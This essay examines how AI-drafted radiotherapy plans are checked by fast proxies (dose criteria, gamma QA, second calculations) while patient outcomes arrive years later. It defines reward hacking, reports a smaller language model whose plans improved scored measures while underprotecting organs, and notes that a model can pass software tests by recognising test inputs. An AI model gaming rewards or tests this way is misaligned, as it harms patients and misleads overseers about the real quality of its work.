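# Overseeing AI when outputs can be checked at once but outcomes take years: the case of radiotherapy plans

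## How a radiotherapy plan is made, and when its results become known

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-rays from a machine that turns around the patient. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point. Radiation damages healthy cells as well as tumour cells, so it matters a great deal where the dose goes, and someone has to work this out for each patient. The resulting plan is the full set of machine instructions, including the direction, shape and intensity of every beam.

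Specialists can take most of a day to make a radiotherapy plan. AI systems now draft one in minutes, and a computer can calculate the dose it will deliver about as fast. But the clinic has to judge the plan long before anyone can know whether the tumour will come back, or whether the patient will be able to swallow normally in five years. The same difficulty arises wherever an AI system's work can be scored quickly but its real effects take years to appear, and radiotherapy is an unusually well-measured case.

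### From scan to treatment

Take a patient with a tumour at the base of the tongue that has spread to lymph nodes in the neck. Head-and-neck cancers are among the hardest to plan for, because the tumour often touches or overlaps organs the patient needs to eat and speak. Many of the AI planning studies use these cancers for that reason.

Planning begins with a CT scan of the patient lying in the treatment position. On this scan a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, outlines everything that matters for the dose. These outlines are called contours, and *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) explains why some are much harder to draw than others. Healthy organs such as the spinal cord and the salivary glands are visible on the scan, and outlining them mostly requires knowledge of anatomy. The tumour is visible too, but its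 edges are often blurred. The tissue around it and along the neck may hold microscopic spread, which no scan can show. The doctor infers the extent of this spread from the tumour's stage and biology and from the known routes of lymph drainage, and doctors disagree most about this part. A margin of some millimetres then allows for small daily shifts in the patient's position. The tumour, the tissue that may hold microscopic spread and the margin together make up the target, which is meant to receive the prescribed dose. The healthy organs near it are called the organs at risk.

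Contouring takes an experienced doctor two to three hours per patient, according to *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023), the protocol for a trial of automated planning in four countries.

The next step is to prescribe a dose, measured in grays (Gy). One gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with twenty head-and-neck patients who all had the same prescription of 70 Gy to a high-dose target and 44 Gy to a second one, in daily portions of 2 Gy. A dose of 70 Gy would warm water by less than a fiftieth of a degree, but it harms tissue by breaking DNA. The daily portions, called fractions, give healthy tissue time to repair itself between sessions. At 2 Gy a day, 70 Gy takes 35 sessions, or seven weeks of weekday treatment.

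A medical physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in building plans) now looks for beams that will deliver this dose, which can take up to another half day. The oncologist reviews the plan and often asks for changes, such as a lower dose to the larynx while still treating the whole target. Several rounds of this can take days (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026, *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*). Once the oncologist approves the plan, the physicists check that the machine can deliver it, often by measuring the dose. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the whole process before treatment can take up to four weeks in rich countries and up to twelve in poorer ones, where staff are scarce.

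Treatment is routine by comparison. But over the seven weeks the patient may lose weight and the tumour may shrink, so that the plan no longer fits the patient's anatomy. The clinic then has to scan, contour and plan again.

### Reading a dose-volume histogram

A plan produces a dose at every point in the scanned part of the body, which is far too much to take in at once. Clinics boil it down to dose criteria, numerical limits and goals for the target and for each organ. Gao, Staring and Dankers (2026), in *Clinical DVH metrics as a loss function for 3D dose prediction*, print the full list that Leiden University Medical Center uses for head-and-neck patients. Some entries are mandatory and others are aims that the planner meets if possible. Three of them are enough to show how the system works:

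- At least 98% of the high-dose target must receive at least 95% of the 70 Gy prescription, that is, 66.5 Gy.
- The hottest 0.03 cubic centimetres of the spinal cord, a cube about 3 mm on each side, must stay at or below 50 Gy.
- The mean dose to each parotid gland, the large salivary gland in front of the ear, should be at most 28 Gy.

The first two are mandatory and the third is an aim. Other groups draw the parotid line at 26 Gy.

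All three come from the same kind of chart, the dose-volume histogram. The horizontal axis shows dose, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of a structure's volume that receives at least that dose, so every curve starts at 100% on the left and falls. Ideally, the target's curve stays at 100% until 70 Gy and then drops sharply, while an organ's curve falls as early as possible. The first criterion depends on the height of the target's curve at 66.5 Gy, where a plan at 99% passes and one at 96% fails. The cord criterion depends on the dose at which the cord's curve reaches zero. The median dose is the dose at which a curve crosses 50%. In the manual plans for Yang and colleagues' twenty patients, the left parotid's median dose averaged 22.7 Gy.

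Software builds the curve by sorting the doses at all the points inside a contour from highest to lowest. Sorting discards the location of each dose, so two plans can have identical curves for the larynx but hot spots in different parts of it. This is one reason doctors also look at the dose on the scan, slice by slice. The curve covers only the tissue inside the contour, so a badly drawn contour produces a normal-looking curve for the wrong tissue.

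### Planning as an optimisation problem

A modern treatment machine can vary the intensity across each beam. Planning software therefore treats a beam as a bundle of narrow beamlets, each with its own intensity, and divides the body into small cubes called voxels. Doubling a beamlet's intensity doubles the dose it leaves everywhere, and doses from different beamlets add up. So the physics fits in one line:

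$$d = Ax$$

Here *x* is the list of beamlet intensities, *d* is the list of voxel doses, and *A* is the dose-influence matrix. The entry of *A* in row *i* and column *j* is the dose that beamlet *j*, at unit intensity, delivers to voxel *i*. The software calculates *A* from the scan and the beam angles.

Going from *x* to *d* is just multiplication. Planning goes the other way. The clinic knows what dose it would like and needs the intensities, and the dose it would really like, 70 Gy in the target and nothing anywhere else, does not exist. Beams have to cross healthy tissue to get to the tumour, and no beamlet can have a negative intensity to cancel out another. The software looks for the best compromise instead. Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning*, give a typical version, in which the software picks the *x* that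 minimises

$$L(x) = \sum_m w_m \lVert A_m x - p_m \rVert^2 + \sum_k w_k \lVert A_k x \rVert^2, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

The first sum runs over the targets and penalises any departure from the prescribed dose *p*. The second runs over the organs at risk and penalises any dose. The weights *w* set how much each structure counts.

A simple example with one beamlet shows how the weights affect a plan. For each unit of intensity, the beamlet delivers 1 Gy to a target voxel and 0.5 Gy to a parotid voxel, and the prescription is 70 Gy. With equal weights, the loss at intensity *x* is (*x* − 70)² + (0.5*x*)², which is smallest at *x* = 56. The target then gets 56 Gy, which is far too little, and the parotid gets 28 Gy. Making the target's weight ten times as large raises the target dose to about 68 Gy, which is enough, but raises the parotid dose to 34 Gy. No weights can bring the target to 66.5 Gy and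 keep the parotid under 26 Gy, because the parotid always gets half the target's dose. Real plans use many beamlets from many angles, which reduces the conflict considerably, but it remains where an organ overlaps the target.

The figures the doctor cares about, the 98% and the 26 Gy, do not appear in this formula. Madondo and colleagues call the weighted loss "a standard proxy for the clinical objective". A human planner solves the problem, looks at the dose-volume histogram, changes some weights and solves it again, until the plan meets the criteria or it becomes clear that it cannot meet them all, which is often the case. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a public test environment for AI planners, scored plans for 60 head-and-neck patients against ten criteria. The expert plans used as the reference met about 74% of the individual criteria, and only 15% of these plans met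 every criterion that applied. A plan that misses a criterion is therefore not necessarily a bad one, and somebody has to decide which criterion to miss.

### Where AI enters

AI is most widely used for contouring, which means outlining tumours and healthy organs on scans. The usual tool is a neural network trained on scans that doctors have already outlined. Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* reported that 81% of UK cancer centres use AI for contouring, with clinicians reviewing the result. The figure comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' latest workforce census, published in June 2026. According to the RCR's *Our specialties*, every UK cancer centre answered the census. *Machine learning applications in radiation oncology* (Brouwer, Dinkla and colleagues, 2020) found that 37% of the physicists who answered its mainly European survey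 worked in a clinic that used machine learning for anything. The two surveys asked different people, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but there is little doubt that use has grown.

The networks do best on organs. Buchner and colleagues note that TotalSegmentator, a well-known research tool, outlines 104 anatomical structures but no radiotherapy targets, because the region of likely spread depends on facts about the patient that the image does not contain. Even on organs, the time saved can be modest. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, about 41% estimated that AI saved them 11 to 20 minutes per case on organ outlines.

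To make the plan itself, many systems first predict the dose. A network takes the scan and the contours and outputs the dose that a good plan for this anatomy would probably give. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 137 patients whom Leiden had treated up to July 2024 and tested it on 37 later ones. Such a network learns the clinic's past practice. The training data do not include how those 137 patients fared afterwards.

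A predicted dose contains no machine instructions, and there may be no set of beams that can produce it. In dose mimicking, an optimiser searches for the deliverable plan whose dose *Ax* is closest to the prediction. Which plan counts as closest again depends on weights. RadOncGym has twelve, covering three target levels, seven organs and two zones of surrounding tissue, and their best values differ from patient to patient.

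Tuning those weights is the tedious part of a human planner's job, and researchers have used AI to do it in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that raise a numerical score. Madondo and colleagues applied it to proton therapy, which uses particles that stop at a chosen depth instead of passing through the body. Their system receives the dose-volume histograms of the current plan, picks one of 22 possible changes to the weights, and reruns the optimiser. The score measures plan quality on a 150-point scale that combines published scoring rules with the hospital's own guidelines. They trained a separate system for each patient, using that patient's scan and simulated changes to it.

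The other way is to have a general-purpose language model do the planner's job. Yang and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to the commercial planning program Eclipse through its scripting interface. In each round, the model received the current doses, the clinical goals and the history of earlier attempts, wrote out its reasoning and proposed new limits for the optimiser. It was given no example plans. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on cervical cancer, in which two language models took 10 and 16 minutes per plan on average. In RadOncGym, the model (GPT-5.6 Sol in the main configuration) sets the twelve weights and decides when to use one of its three full runs of the optimiser.

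Wang and colleagues combine the two methods. Reinforcement learning drafts five proton plans for a patient. If the doctor wants something different, a language model takes an instruction in ordinary words, such as a request to spare an organ better without losing target coverage. The model searches the earlier drafts for one closer to the request and proposes specific changes, which the user must confirm before the software applies them.

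Most of these are research systems tested on past patients, but automated planning is also on the market. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Radformation's automated planning module, OptiPlan, for clinical use (Imaging Technology News, *Automated VMAT Planning Receives FDA Clearance*, 2026). The module makes plans for machines that rotate around the patient while the beam is on. Chow's review of the field, *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (2026), concluded that such tools work best when they support clinical judgement and people still make the decisions.

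### When the evidence arrives

For the patient with the tongue tumour, information about the plan comes in roughly this order:

| What becomes known | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated dose | Minutes after optimisation | Mean parotid dose of 25 Gy |
| Measured dose | Hours to days, before the first session | The machine delivers what the software calculated |
| Acute side effects | From the second or third week of treatment; most fade within three months | Sore mouth, reddened skin, loss of taste |
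| Late toxicity | From about three months to decades after treatment | Lasting dry mouth, trouble swallowing, death of bone in the jaw, a new cancer that the radiation caused |
| Recurrence | Mostly within two to three years, sometimes later | Tumour regrowth inside or outside the target |
| Survival | Trials usually report it at two, three or five years | Alive at five years |

The first two rows list results about the plan, which arrive while the clinic can still change it. The other four list results about the patient. A dose can't be undone once delivered, and the patient has already received much of it by the time acute side effects appear and all of it by the time late toxicity appears.

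The results in the later rows are also harder to interpret. A dry mouth may come from the parotid dose, from a drug, or from dose to the smaller salivary glands, which may not have been outlined. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that differences in how accurately clinics position their patients can change outcomes independently of the contours or the plan. Each patient is treated once, so no one finds out what the rejected plan would have done.

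Meanwhile the software changes. In 2018 Mirada's DLCExpert became the first deep-learning contouring product with US clearance, but Mirada has since left the market. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, which covered radiotherapy departments in eight English hospital trusts, found several moving from DLCExpert to another product. One had used three different AI tools in consecutive years. A patient whose organs DLCExpert outlined in 2020 could still develop late toxicity in the 2030s, and anything doctors learn from that will be about a product that is no longer sold.

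### Verifiers, proxies and rewards

In AI research, a *verifier* is any procedure that scores an output quickly enough for people to select or train on the score, such as calculating a plan's dose and comparing it with the criteria. Miao and colleagues use the word only for a faster, rougher estimate. A full run of their optimiser takes several minutes, so they trained a set of small statistical models to estimate how much a full run would improve the plan's results on the criteria. The models use the proposed weights and a summary of the patient's anatomy and predicted dose. The researchers state that this verifier does not check whether a plan is physically feasible.

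The *outcome* is what happens to the patient: whether the tumour stays away, how long the patient lives, and with what side effects and quality of life. A *proxy* is a quantity that someone measures or rewards in place of the one that matters. For example, mean parotid dose is a proxy for how much saliva the patient will have left. In RadOncGym, the quick estimate is a proxy for the violation of the dose criteria, which is itself a proxy for harm to the patient. Miao and colleagues could test the first proxy in an afternoon by running the optimiser and comparing its results with the estimates, but testing the second would require following patients for years.

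A system's *reward* is the score it is trained or set to maximise. For Madondo and colleagues' planner, the reward is the change in the 150-point score after each adjustment, so an adjustment that raises a plan from 120 points to 126 gives a reward of 6. The 150-point score is calculated entirely from the dose distribution.

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving the goal it was meant to represent, or while damaging that goal. Yang and colleagues saw the kind of plans it could produce when they ran a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, without background information about how the optimiser's settings behave. Its plans had milder hot spots than the clinical plans and fitted the high-dose region more tightly around the target, which both count as improvements. But they also gave the brainstem an average maximum dose of 28 Gy, compared with 22 Gy in the clinical plans, and gave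 more dose to the parotids and the larynx. Yang and colleagues concluded that the better scores came from poor protection of the organs. Nobody had trained the model on those two measures, so this was bad planning rather than reward hacking, but a system rewarded only for hot spots and fit would learn to produce such plans.

*Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. In Wang and colleagues' system, for example, a separate AI agent looks up the clinical limits, compares the plan before and after each change and flags any violations. This helps an oncologist who has twenty structures to track and other patients waiting. But the agent and the oncologist both work from the same dose figures, without the patient's five-year follow-up results.

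## What a physical check proves and what it takes for granted

An oncologist who approves the plan for the tongue tumour accepts at least seven claims. A physicist can test some of them within hours, but there are others that nobody can test on this patient.

| Claim | What tests it |
|---|---|
| The software calculated the dose correctly | A second, independent calculation, or a measurement |
| The machine will deliver that dose | A measurement |
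| The dose meets the criteria | Arithmetic on the dose-volume histogram |
| The contours are right | Another doctor's opinion |
| The anatomy stays as it was on the scan | Imaging during the weeks of treatment |
| The criteria are the right ones | The outcomes of earlier patients |
| This patient's tissues respond like the average patient's | Usually nothing, until the outcome arrives |

The dose calculation, the delivery and the contour can each be wrong while the others are right. The software may calculate the dose perfectly and the machine may deliver it to within 1%, even though the target's contour leaves out part of the tumour. Physical checks test only the calculation and the delivery. Comparing the dose with the criteria is simple arithmetic, but it uses the software's dose and the doctor's contour, so an error in either carries over into the result.

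### Calculating the dose a second time

In an independent dose calculation, a second program recalculates the dose from the same scan and machine instructions, using its own model of the treatment beam. The physicist then compares the two results. Guidance on these programs has concentrated on the dose at single points, according to *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, but most of the programs can now calculate the whole three-dimensional dose. The check needs no time on the treatment machine, so a clinic can run it on every plan.

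The more independent the two programs are, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides that the dose is correct. If both use the same wrong figure for the strength of the machine's beam, they will agree on a wrong dose. The calculation also assumes that the machine delivers the plan correctly. Dozens of thin metal leaves slide in and out of the beam to shape it, and a calculation made beforehand cannot detect a leaf that sticks.

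### The gamma index

*Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018) is the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's guidance on testing a treatment plan by running the beam. (IMRT is intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which the intensity varies across each beam, and QA is quality assurance.) The physicist first has the software calculate what dose the plan's instructions would produce in a phantom, a uniform block with detectors in or on it. The machine then irradiates the phantom, and the physicist compares the measured dose with the calculated one. If they agree, the clinic infers that the patient will get the right dose too. But the phantom contains no bone or airway, so the measurement doesn't test how well the software handles bone and air. It also can't reveal that a patient is lying in the wrong position.

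Comparing two dose distributions is harder than it sounds. Where the dose is nearly flat, subtracting one from the other works well. Beside the target, though, the dose may fall by several per cent per millimetre, and there a harmless shift of a millimetre produces a large difference. The gamma index deals with this by allowing for an error in dose and an error in position together. For a measured point at position *r* with dose *D*<sub>m</sub>(*r*), the software looks at the calculated dose *D*<sub>c</sub> at every nearby position *s* and finds the smallest value of

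$$\Gamma(r, s) = \sqrt{\frac{|s - r|^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{\left(D_c(s) - D_m(r)\right)^2}{\Delta D^2}}, \qquad \gamma(r) = \min_s \Gamma(r, s).$$

Here Δ*d* is the allowance for distance and Δ*D* the allowance for dose. Miften and colleagues recommend 2 mm for distance and, for dose, 3% of a dose near the plan's maximum rather than 3% of the dose at the point itself. A point passes if γ is at most 1.

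Take a point on the steep slope beside the target, in a session with a maximum dose of 2 Gy. The dose allowance is then 0.06 Gy. The detector measures 1.60 Gy where the plan has only 1.50 Gy, but the planned dose rises by 0.08 Gy for each millimetre towards the target:

| Distance from the measured point | Planned dose there | Distance term | Dose term | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.50 Gy | 0 | (0.10/0.06)² = 2.78 | 1.67 |
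| 1 mm | 1.58 Gy | (1/2)² = 0.25 | (0.02/0.06)² = 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 2 mm | 1.66 Gy | (2/2)² = 1.00 | (0.06/0.06)² = 1.00 | 1.41 |

The smallest value is 0.60, so the point passes comfortably (a finer search would find 0.59). In a flat region, the same error of 0.10 Gy would give 1.67 and fail. If the error repeats in all 35 sessions, this spot receives 3.5 Gy more than planned. Whether that matters depends on whether the spot is in muscle or the spinal cord, which the formula does not take into account.

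The clinic then calculates the percentage of points that pass. Miften and colleagues recommend at least 95%. Below 90%, they advise against using the plan unless the failing points lie where the differences don't matter clinically. Like the dose-volume histogram, a pass rate leaves out location. On a film 20 cm square, 5% of the area is 20 square centimetres, which could be harmless specks all over the film or a single patch many times the cross-section of the spinal cord. Miften and colleagues therefore ask physicists to look at where the failures are and how large they are.

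Miften and colleagues based the 95% and 90% limits on published measurements and their own clinical experience, not on studies of patients, so the limits describe roughly what a competent clinic can achieve. They also sent test cases to the makers of gamma software. For one real treatment plan, with allowances of 2% and 2 mm, the benchmark pass rate was 93.0%, and the five products that took part gave between 87.2% and 92.1%. A clinic with a 90% limit and these allowances would have passed the plan with three of the products and rejected it with two.

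### Do pass rates pick out the bad plans?

To test whether the gamma pass rate falls as errors in organ dose grow, Nelms and colleagues (2011), in *Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates*, introduced four kinds of known error into 24 head-and-neck plans, giving 96 cases. For each case they compared the pass rate with the resulting errors in the parotid, spinal cord, larynx and target doses. If the pass rate were a good guide to these errors, the correlation would be strongly negative. The correlations ran from −0.30 to 0.65, and the larger ones were positive, meaning that some of the biggest errors in organ dose occurred in plans with high pass rates.

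Nelms and colleagues deliberately tuned the errors to produce the pass rates clinics usually see, so their result applies to errors that pass the check, and gross errors might well show up. They also checked each beam separately. *Sensitivity of a helical diode array device to delivery errors*, a small study that measured whole plans, reached a more favourable conclusion. In that study, gamma analysis combined with an absolute dose measurement at the centre and a look at where the errors lay caught the simulated errors that could have affected patients.

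More recent work also shows that gamma is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. *Evaluation of a Monte Carlo based EPID system* (2025) reports that pass rates fell steadily as researchers increased errors in beam output, position and field size. But in *Patient‐specific quality assurance for extremely small field sizes*, published late that year, the effect depended on the direction of the error. When the output was too high or the leaves were too far open, the pass rate at first stayed level or even rose, and fell only as the error grew.

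Clinic records are less encouraging. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that measuring the dose at a single point detected plan errors, but gamma analysis detected practically none. About 2.3% of plans failed the checks, a rate that hardly changed over the years, and the review warned that a clinic whose plans never fail may have an insensitive check. The clinic in *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* had measured about 4,000 plans in three years without finding an error that required a new plan. It had to repeat about 15% of the measurements because of problems such as faulty equipment or mistakes in setting up the check. Its staff also read through patients' charts and found data-entry errors that the measurements had missed.

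Four thousand passes could mean that the plans were all fine or that the check could not detect faults. An outside test can help to show which. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), a US organisation that vets hospitals for clinical trials, sends each hospital a phantom modelled on a human head and neck. The hospital scans the phantom, plans a treatment and delivers it as if to a patient. According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, 763 institutions did this between 2001 and 2011, in 1,139 irradiations. Of these irradiations, 82% came within 7% of the planned dose and 4 mm of the planned position. Only 69% would have passed with a 5% dose limit. The actual pass rate rose over the decade from about 69% to 91%.

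So IROC knew which deliveries had failed, and it could look up what the same hospitals' own checks had found. *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (2014) compared the two for 855 irradiations. The hospitals' checks had flagged between 2% and 18% of the failures, depending on how one read their results. Moving the pass mark didn't help, because no threshold separated good deliveries from bad ones well. The result is worse given that hospitals typically check to 3%, a stricter tolerance than the 7% the phantom allowed.

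The phantom also exposes mistakes in scanning and positioning, which the hospitals' checks do not cover, so those checks cannot fairly be expected to catch everything. But 74% of the failures between 2001 and 2011 involved only the dose, and many of these seem to start in the planning software's model of the beam. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites earlier work in which calculation errors affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones.

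If calculation errors are a common cause of failure, a second calculation should detect more failures than a measurement does. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (2019) found recalculation 12 times as sensitive to failing phantoms. In an earlier conference presentation, Kry reported that recalculation detected 72% of failing phantoms and measurement 6%. Only 18 of the 337 phantoms in that presentation had failed, so the difference, though large, is 13 detections against one. Neither method worked well for modest errors, where a phantom did poorly without failing. A clinic that stopped measuring altogether would also lose its only direct test of the machine before treatment.

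### How far experts' contours differ

All of this evidence concerns whether the dose matches the plan. The criteria apply to the dose inside a contour, and contours vary more than doses do. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2017) draws on a systematic review of 119 studies in which several people outlined the same structures. Every study found considerable differences, often of centimetres, among experienced oncologists as well as trainees. Radiotherapy delivery, by contrast, now approaches millimetre precision.

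In one of the studies they describe, seven doctors outlined the parotid glands of ten throat-cancer patients whose treatment had been planned to spare those glands. In the plans the patients received, the mean parotid dose was always within 10% of 24 Gy. When the researchers kept the same dose distribution but used the new contours, the mean dose was within that range for only a little over half of the glands. For 46% of the new contours, the histogram changed so much that the clinic would have made a different plan. The parotid is a visible organ with a known shape, so it is one of the easier structures to outline.

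Targets are harder to outline consistently. In a study of cervical cancer, five radiation oncologists and two gynaecologists agreed well about the visible anatomy, but when they drew the region that might contain microscopic disease, the largest volume for a patient was about four times the smallest. The tissue that all the radiation oncologists included was only 11% to 13% of the tissue that at least one of them included. Chang and colleagues think the two professions differ on where disease is likely to spread because surgeons remove a tumour with a small margin, while radiation oncologists treat a wide area.

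Not every disagreement affects the dose much. Three of the 13 studies that looked at the effect on target coverage found no significant change. Shared guidelines can also reduce disagreement. In a study of rectal cancer, they raised an index of agreement between four oncologists from 0.57 to 0.69. But closer agreement doesn't mean the contours are more accurate. When 23 specialists outlined cervical tumours on both CT and MRI, they agreed more closely on CT, although MRI shows these tumours better. Researchers don't have a known correct contour to check against, so they compare contours with those of a recognised expert or with a consensus. The contouring networks have the same limitation because they learn from doctors' outlines.

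Anatomy also moves after the scan. Clinics take images during treatment to check the patient's position, and some measure the radiation that reaches or leaves the patient's body, which is called in vivo dosimetry. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, which several British professional bodies wrote together, recommends in vivo dosimetry at the start of treatment for most patients. Treatment has already begun by then, but many sessions usually remain in which to correct a mistake.

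### Nine years of low doses in North Staffordshire

The fast checks leave out so much that they can miss a serious error. The case of one British hospital suggests that such an error can take a very long time to show up in patients' outcomes.

The hospital was the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary, which is named in a parliamentary motion (Fisher, 1992, *Cancer Treatment In North Staffs*) but mostly not in the official accounts. Until 1982, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, staff worked out doses by hand and usually treated patients with the skin 100 cm from the radiation source. In the isocentric technique, the machine turns around a point inside the tumour. That point is 100 cm from the source, so the skin is nearer. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so staff corrected for the shorter distance by hand.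 In the autumn of 1982 the hospital started using a planning computer that made the same correction automatically. Nobody realised this, so staff kept applying their own correction as well, and a hospital physicist approved the procedure.

As a rough calculation, if the tumour lies 10 cm below the skin, the skin is 90 cm from the source and the correction factor is (90/100)², or 0.81. Applying the factor one extra time cuts the treatment time, and therefore the dose, by 19%. At a depth of 5 cm the loss is about 10%, and at 19 cm about 34%. The IAEA gives the actual range as 5% to 35%. For many patients, the isocentric sessions were only part of the treatment.

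The error affected 1,045 patients. The IAEA reports that 492 of them developed local recurrences "that could be attributed to the error", though this doesn't mean that all 492 would have been cured at the full dose. Other official accounts differ slightly. Public Health England's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting* gives the same number of patients and underdoses of 5% to 30%, while the Royal College of Radiologists describes what appears to be the same case with 1,094 patients and underdoses of 20% to 30%.

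In 1991 the hospital installed a new planning computer, and its calculations disagreed with those from the old one. This disagreement revealed the error after nine years.

According to the IAEA, the patients' outcomes had not revealed the error because an underdose "does not produce recognizable symptoms". If anything, the patients would have had milder side effects than expected. The harm took the form of recurrences, which appear months or years later and which every oncologist also sees in patients who had the right dose. The hospital also had no good comparison, because isocentric treatment had been rare there before the computer arrived, and afterwards only about 6% of patients received it, who presumably differed from the rest.

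The error probably affected enough patients for an audit to detect the extra recurrences. About 116 patients a year were affected, and 47% of them had a recurrence. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate at the full dose would have been 35%. The hospital would then have expected about 41 recurrences among a year's patients, give or take 5, but would have had about 55. An audit could have noticed this excess in a single year's patients, once a few years had passed for the recurrences to appear. But someone would have had to count the recurrences and compare them with a reliable full-dose rate for the same mix of cancers and stages.

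Overdoses tend to be noticed sooner, but not always. At a hospital in Maryland in 1987 and 1988, an outdated computer file led to doses 75% too high. According to the IAEA, staff saw reddened skin on several patients and told the oncologist, but the hospital took it for a normal reaction, and the error lasted 13 months. In Exeter, 207 patients received 25% too much after staff miscalibrated a new radiation source. The source was installed on 12 February 1988 and the problem surfaced on 12 July, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of the British parliament. The British Medical Journal recalled in *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (1992) that many radiotherapists then began to wonder whether a systematic underdose might also be going on somewhere. Such an underdose was already under way, and it continued for three more years.

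This case partly supports fast checks. A measurement would have exposed a 19% shortfall in the first patient if the physicist had compared absolute doses. Some clinics used to rescale the measured dose to match the plan before comparing the two, which hides a uniform shortfall, and Miften and colleagues advise against it. The check would also have needed to include the correction that staff made by hand, because the computer's own calculation was right and any test of the computer alone would have passed.

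### Software tests, proofs and training on verifiers

Other fields have fast verifiers too, and they differ in how much a pass proves. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing proves little about inputs that nobody chose. For instance, the planning program at a hospital in Panama let users enter up to four shielding blocks per beam. In August 2000, staff who needed a fifth found that they could enter several blocks at once as if they were a single one. The program accepted this without a warning and calculated treatment times about twice the correct length. The error affected 28 patients, and the IAEA counts at least five deaths related to the overdose. Tests with four blocks entered in the normal way would not have found the fault.

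A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought of. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to read it all to trust the result. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the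 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

People do have to read the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Stating this in Lean takes a few lines, plus the definitions they rely on. If those lines meant something subtly different, the computer would have certified a proof of the wrong theorem. Once mathematicians have confirmed that the statement is right and the checker is sound, the question is settled, and no result that arrives five years later can reopen it.

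Checking a plan against its dose criteria is just as mechanical, and for a given dose and contour the answer is just as certain. But while the Lean statement expresses exactly what mathematicians wanted to know, no one can write down what an oncologist wants in terms a computer could evaluate at the time of planning. The oncologist wants the patient to be free of the tumour and able to swallow. "Mean parotid dose of at most 26 Gy" stands in for part of that goal, and whether it is a good stand-in depends on how earlier patients fared, which can't be determined by reading the criterion carefully.

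The difference matters more when the verifier is used for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one, for instance 1 if the proof or test passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a weight of 0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.25. Because no person has to grade the attempts, training can use enormous numbers of them.

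"Verifiable" means only that a program can compute the score. If the proof checker is sound and the statement is right, a model can't earn the reward without proving the theorem, but it can pass software tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Madondo and colleagues' 150-point plan score is also a verifiable reward in this sense, but the parotid part of such a score depends on somebody's outline of the parotid. If one expert's outline is replaced with another's, as in the study of the ten throat-cancer patients, the reward can change even though the dose to the patient stays the same.

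## Predicting harm and cure from dose

Dose criteria are only useful if dose predicts how patients fare. Radiobiologists use one formula to estimate how many cells a dose kills, and others to turn a whole dose distribution into a probability of tumour control (TCP) or of a complication in healthy tissue (NTCP). A computer can evaluate them all within seconds of finishing a plan, but their parameters come from patients treated years earlier.

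### Counting surviving cells

The linear-quadratic model gives the fraction *S* of cells that survive a single dose *d*:

$$S = e^{-(\alpha d + \beta d^2)}$$

The constants α and β describe how sensitive the tissue is. One common reading is that α covers lethal damage from a single hit and β covers damage from two hits that combine. If cells repair themselves fully between sessions, every session kills the same fraction, and *n* sessions have an effect of *n*(α*d* + β*d*²). Dividing this by α gives the biologically effective dose:

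$$\mathrm{BED} = nd\left(1 + \frac{d}{\alpha/\beta}\right)$$

BED is the total dose that would have the same effect if the clinic gave it in infinitely small portions. The ratio α/β, in grays, sets how much the size of each session matters. Ghislain, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning*, use the conventional values, about 10 Gy for tumours and 3 Gy for healthy tissue that reacts late. Here is what these values imply for two ways of treating the tongue tumour:

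| Schedule | Total dose | BED, tumour | BED, late-reacting tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 sessions of 2 Gy | 70 Gy | 84 Gy | 117 Gy |
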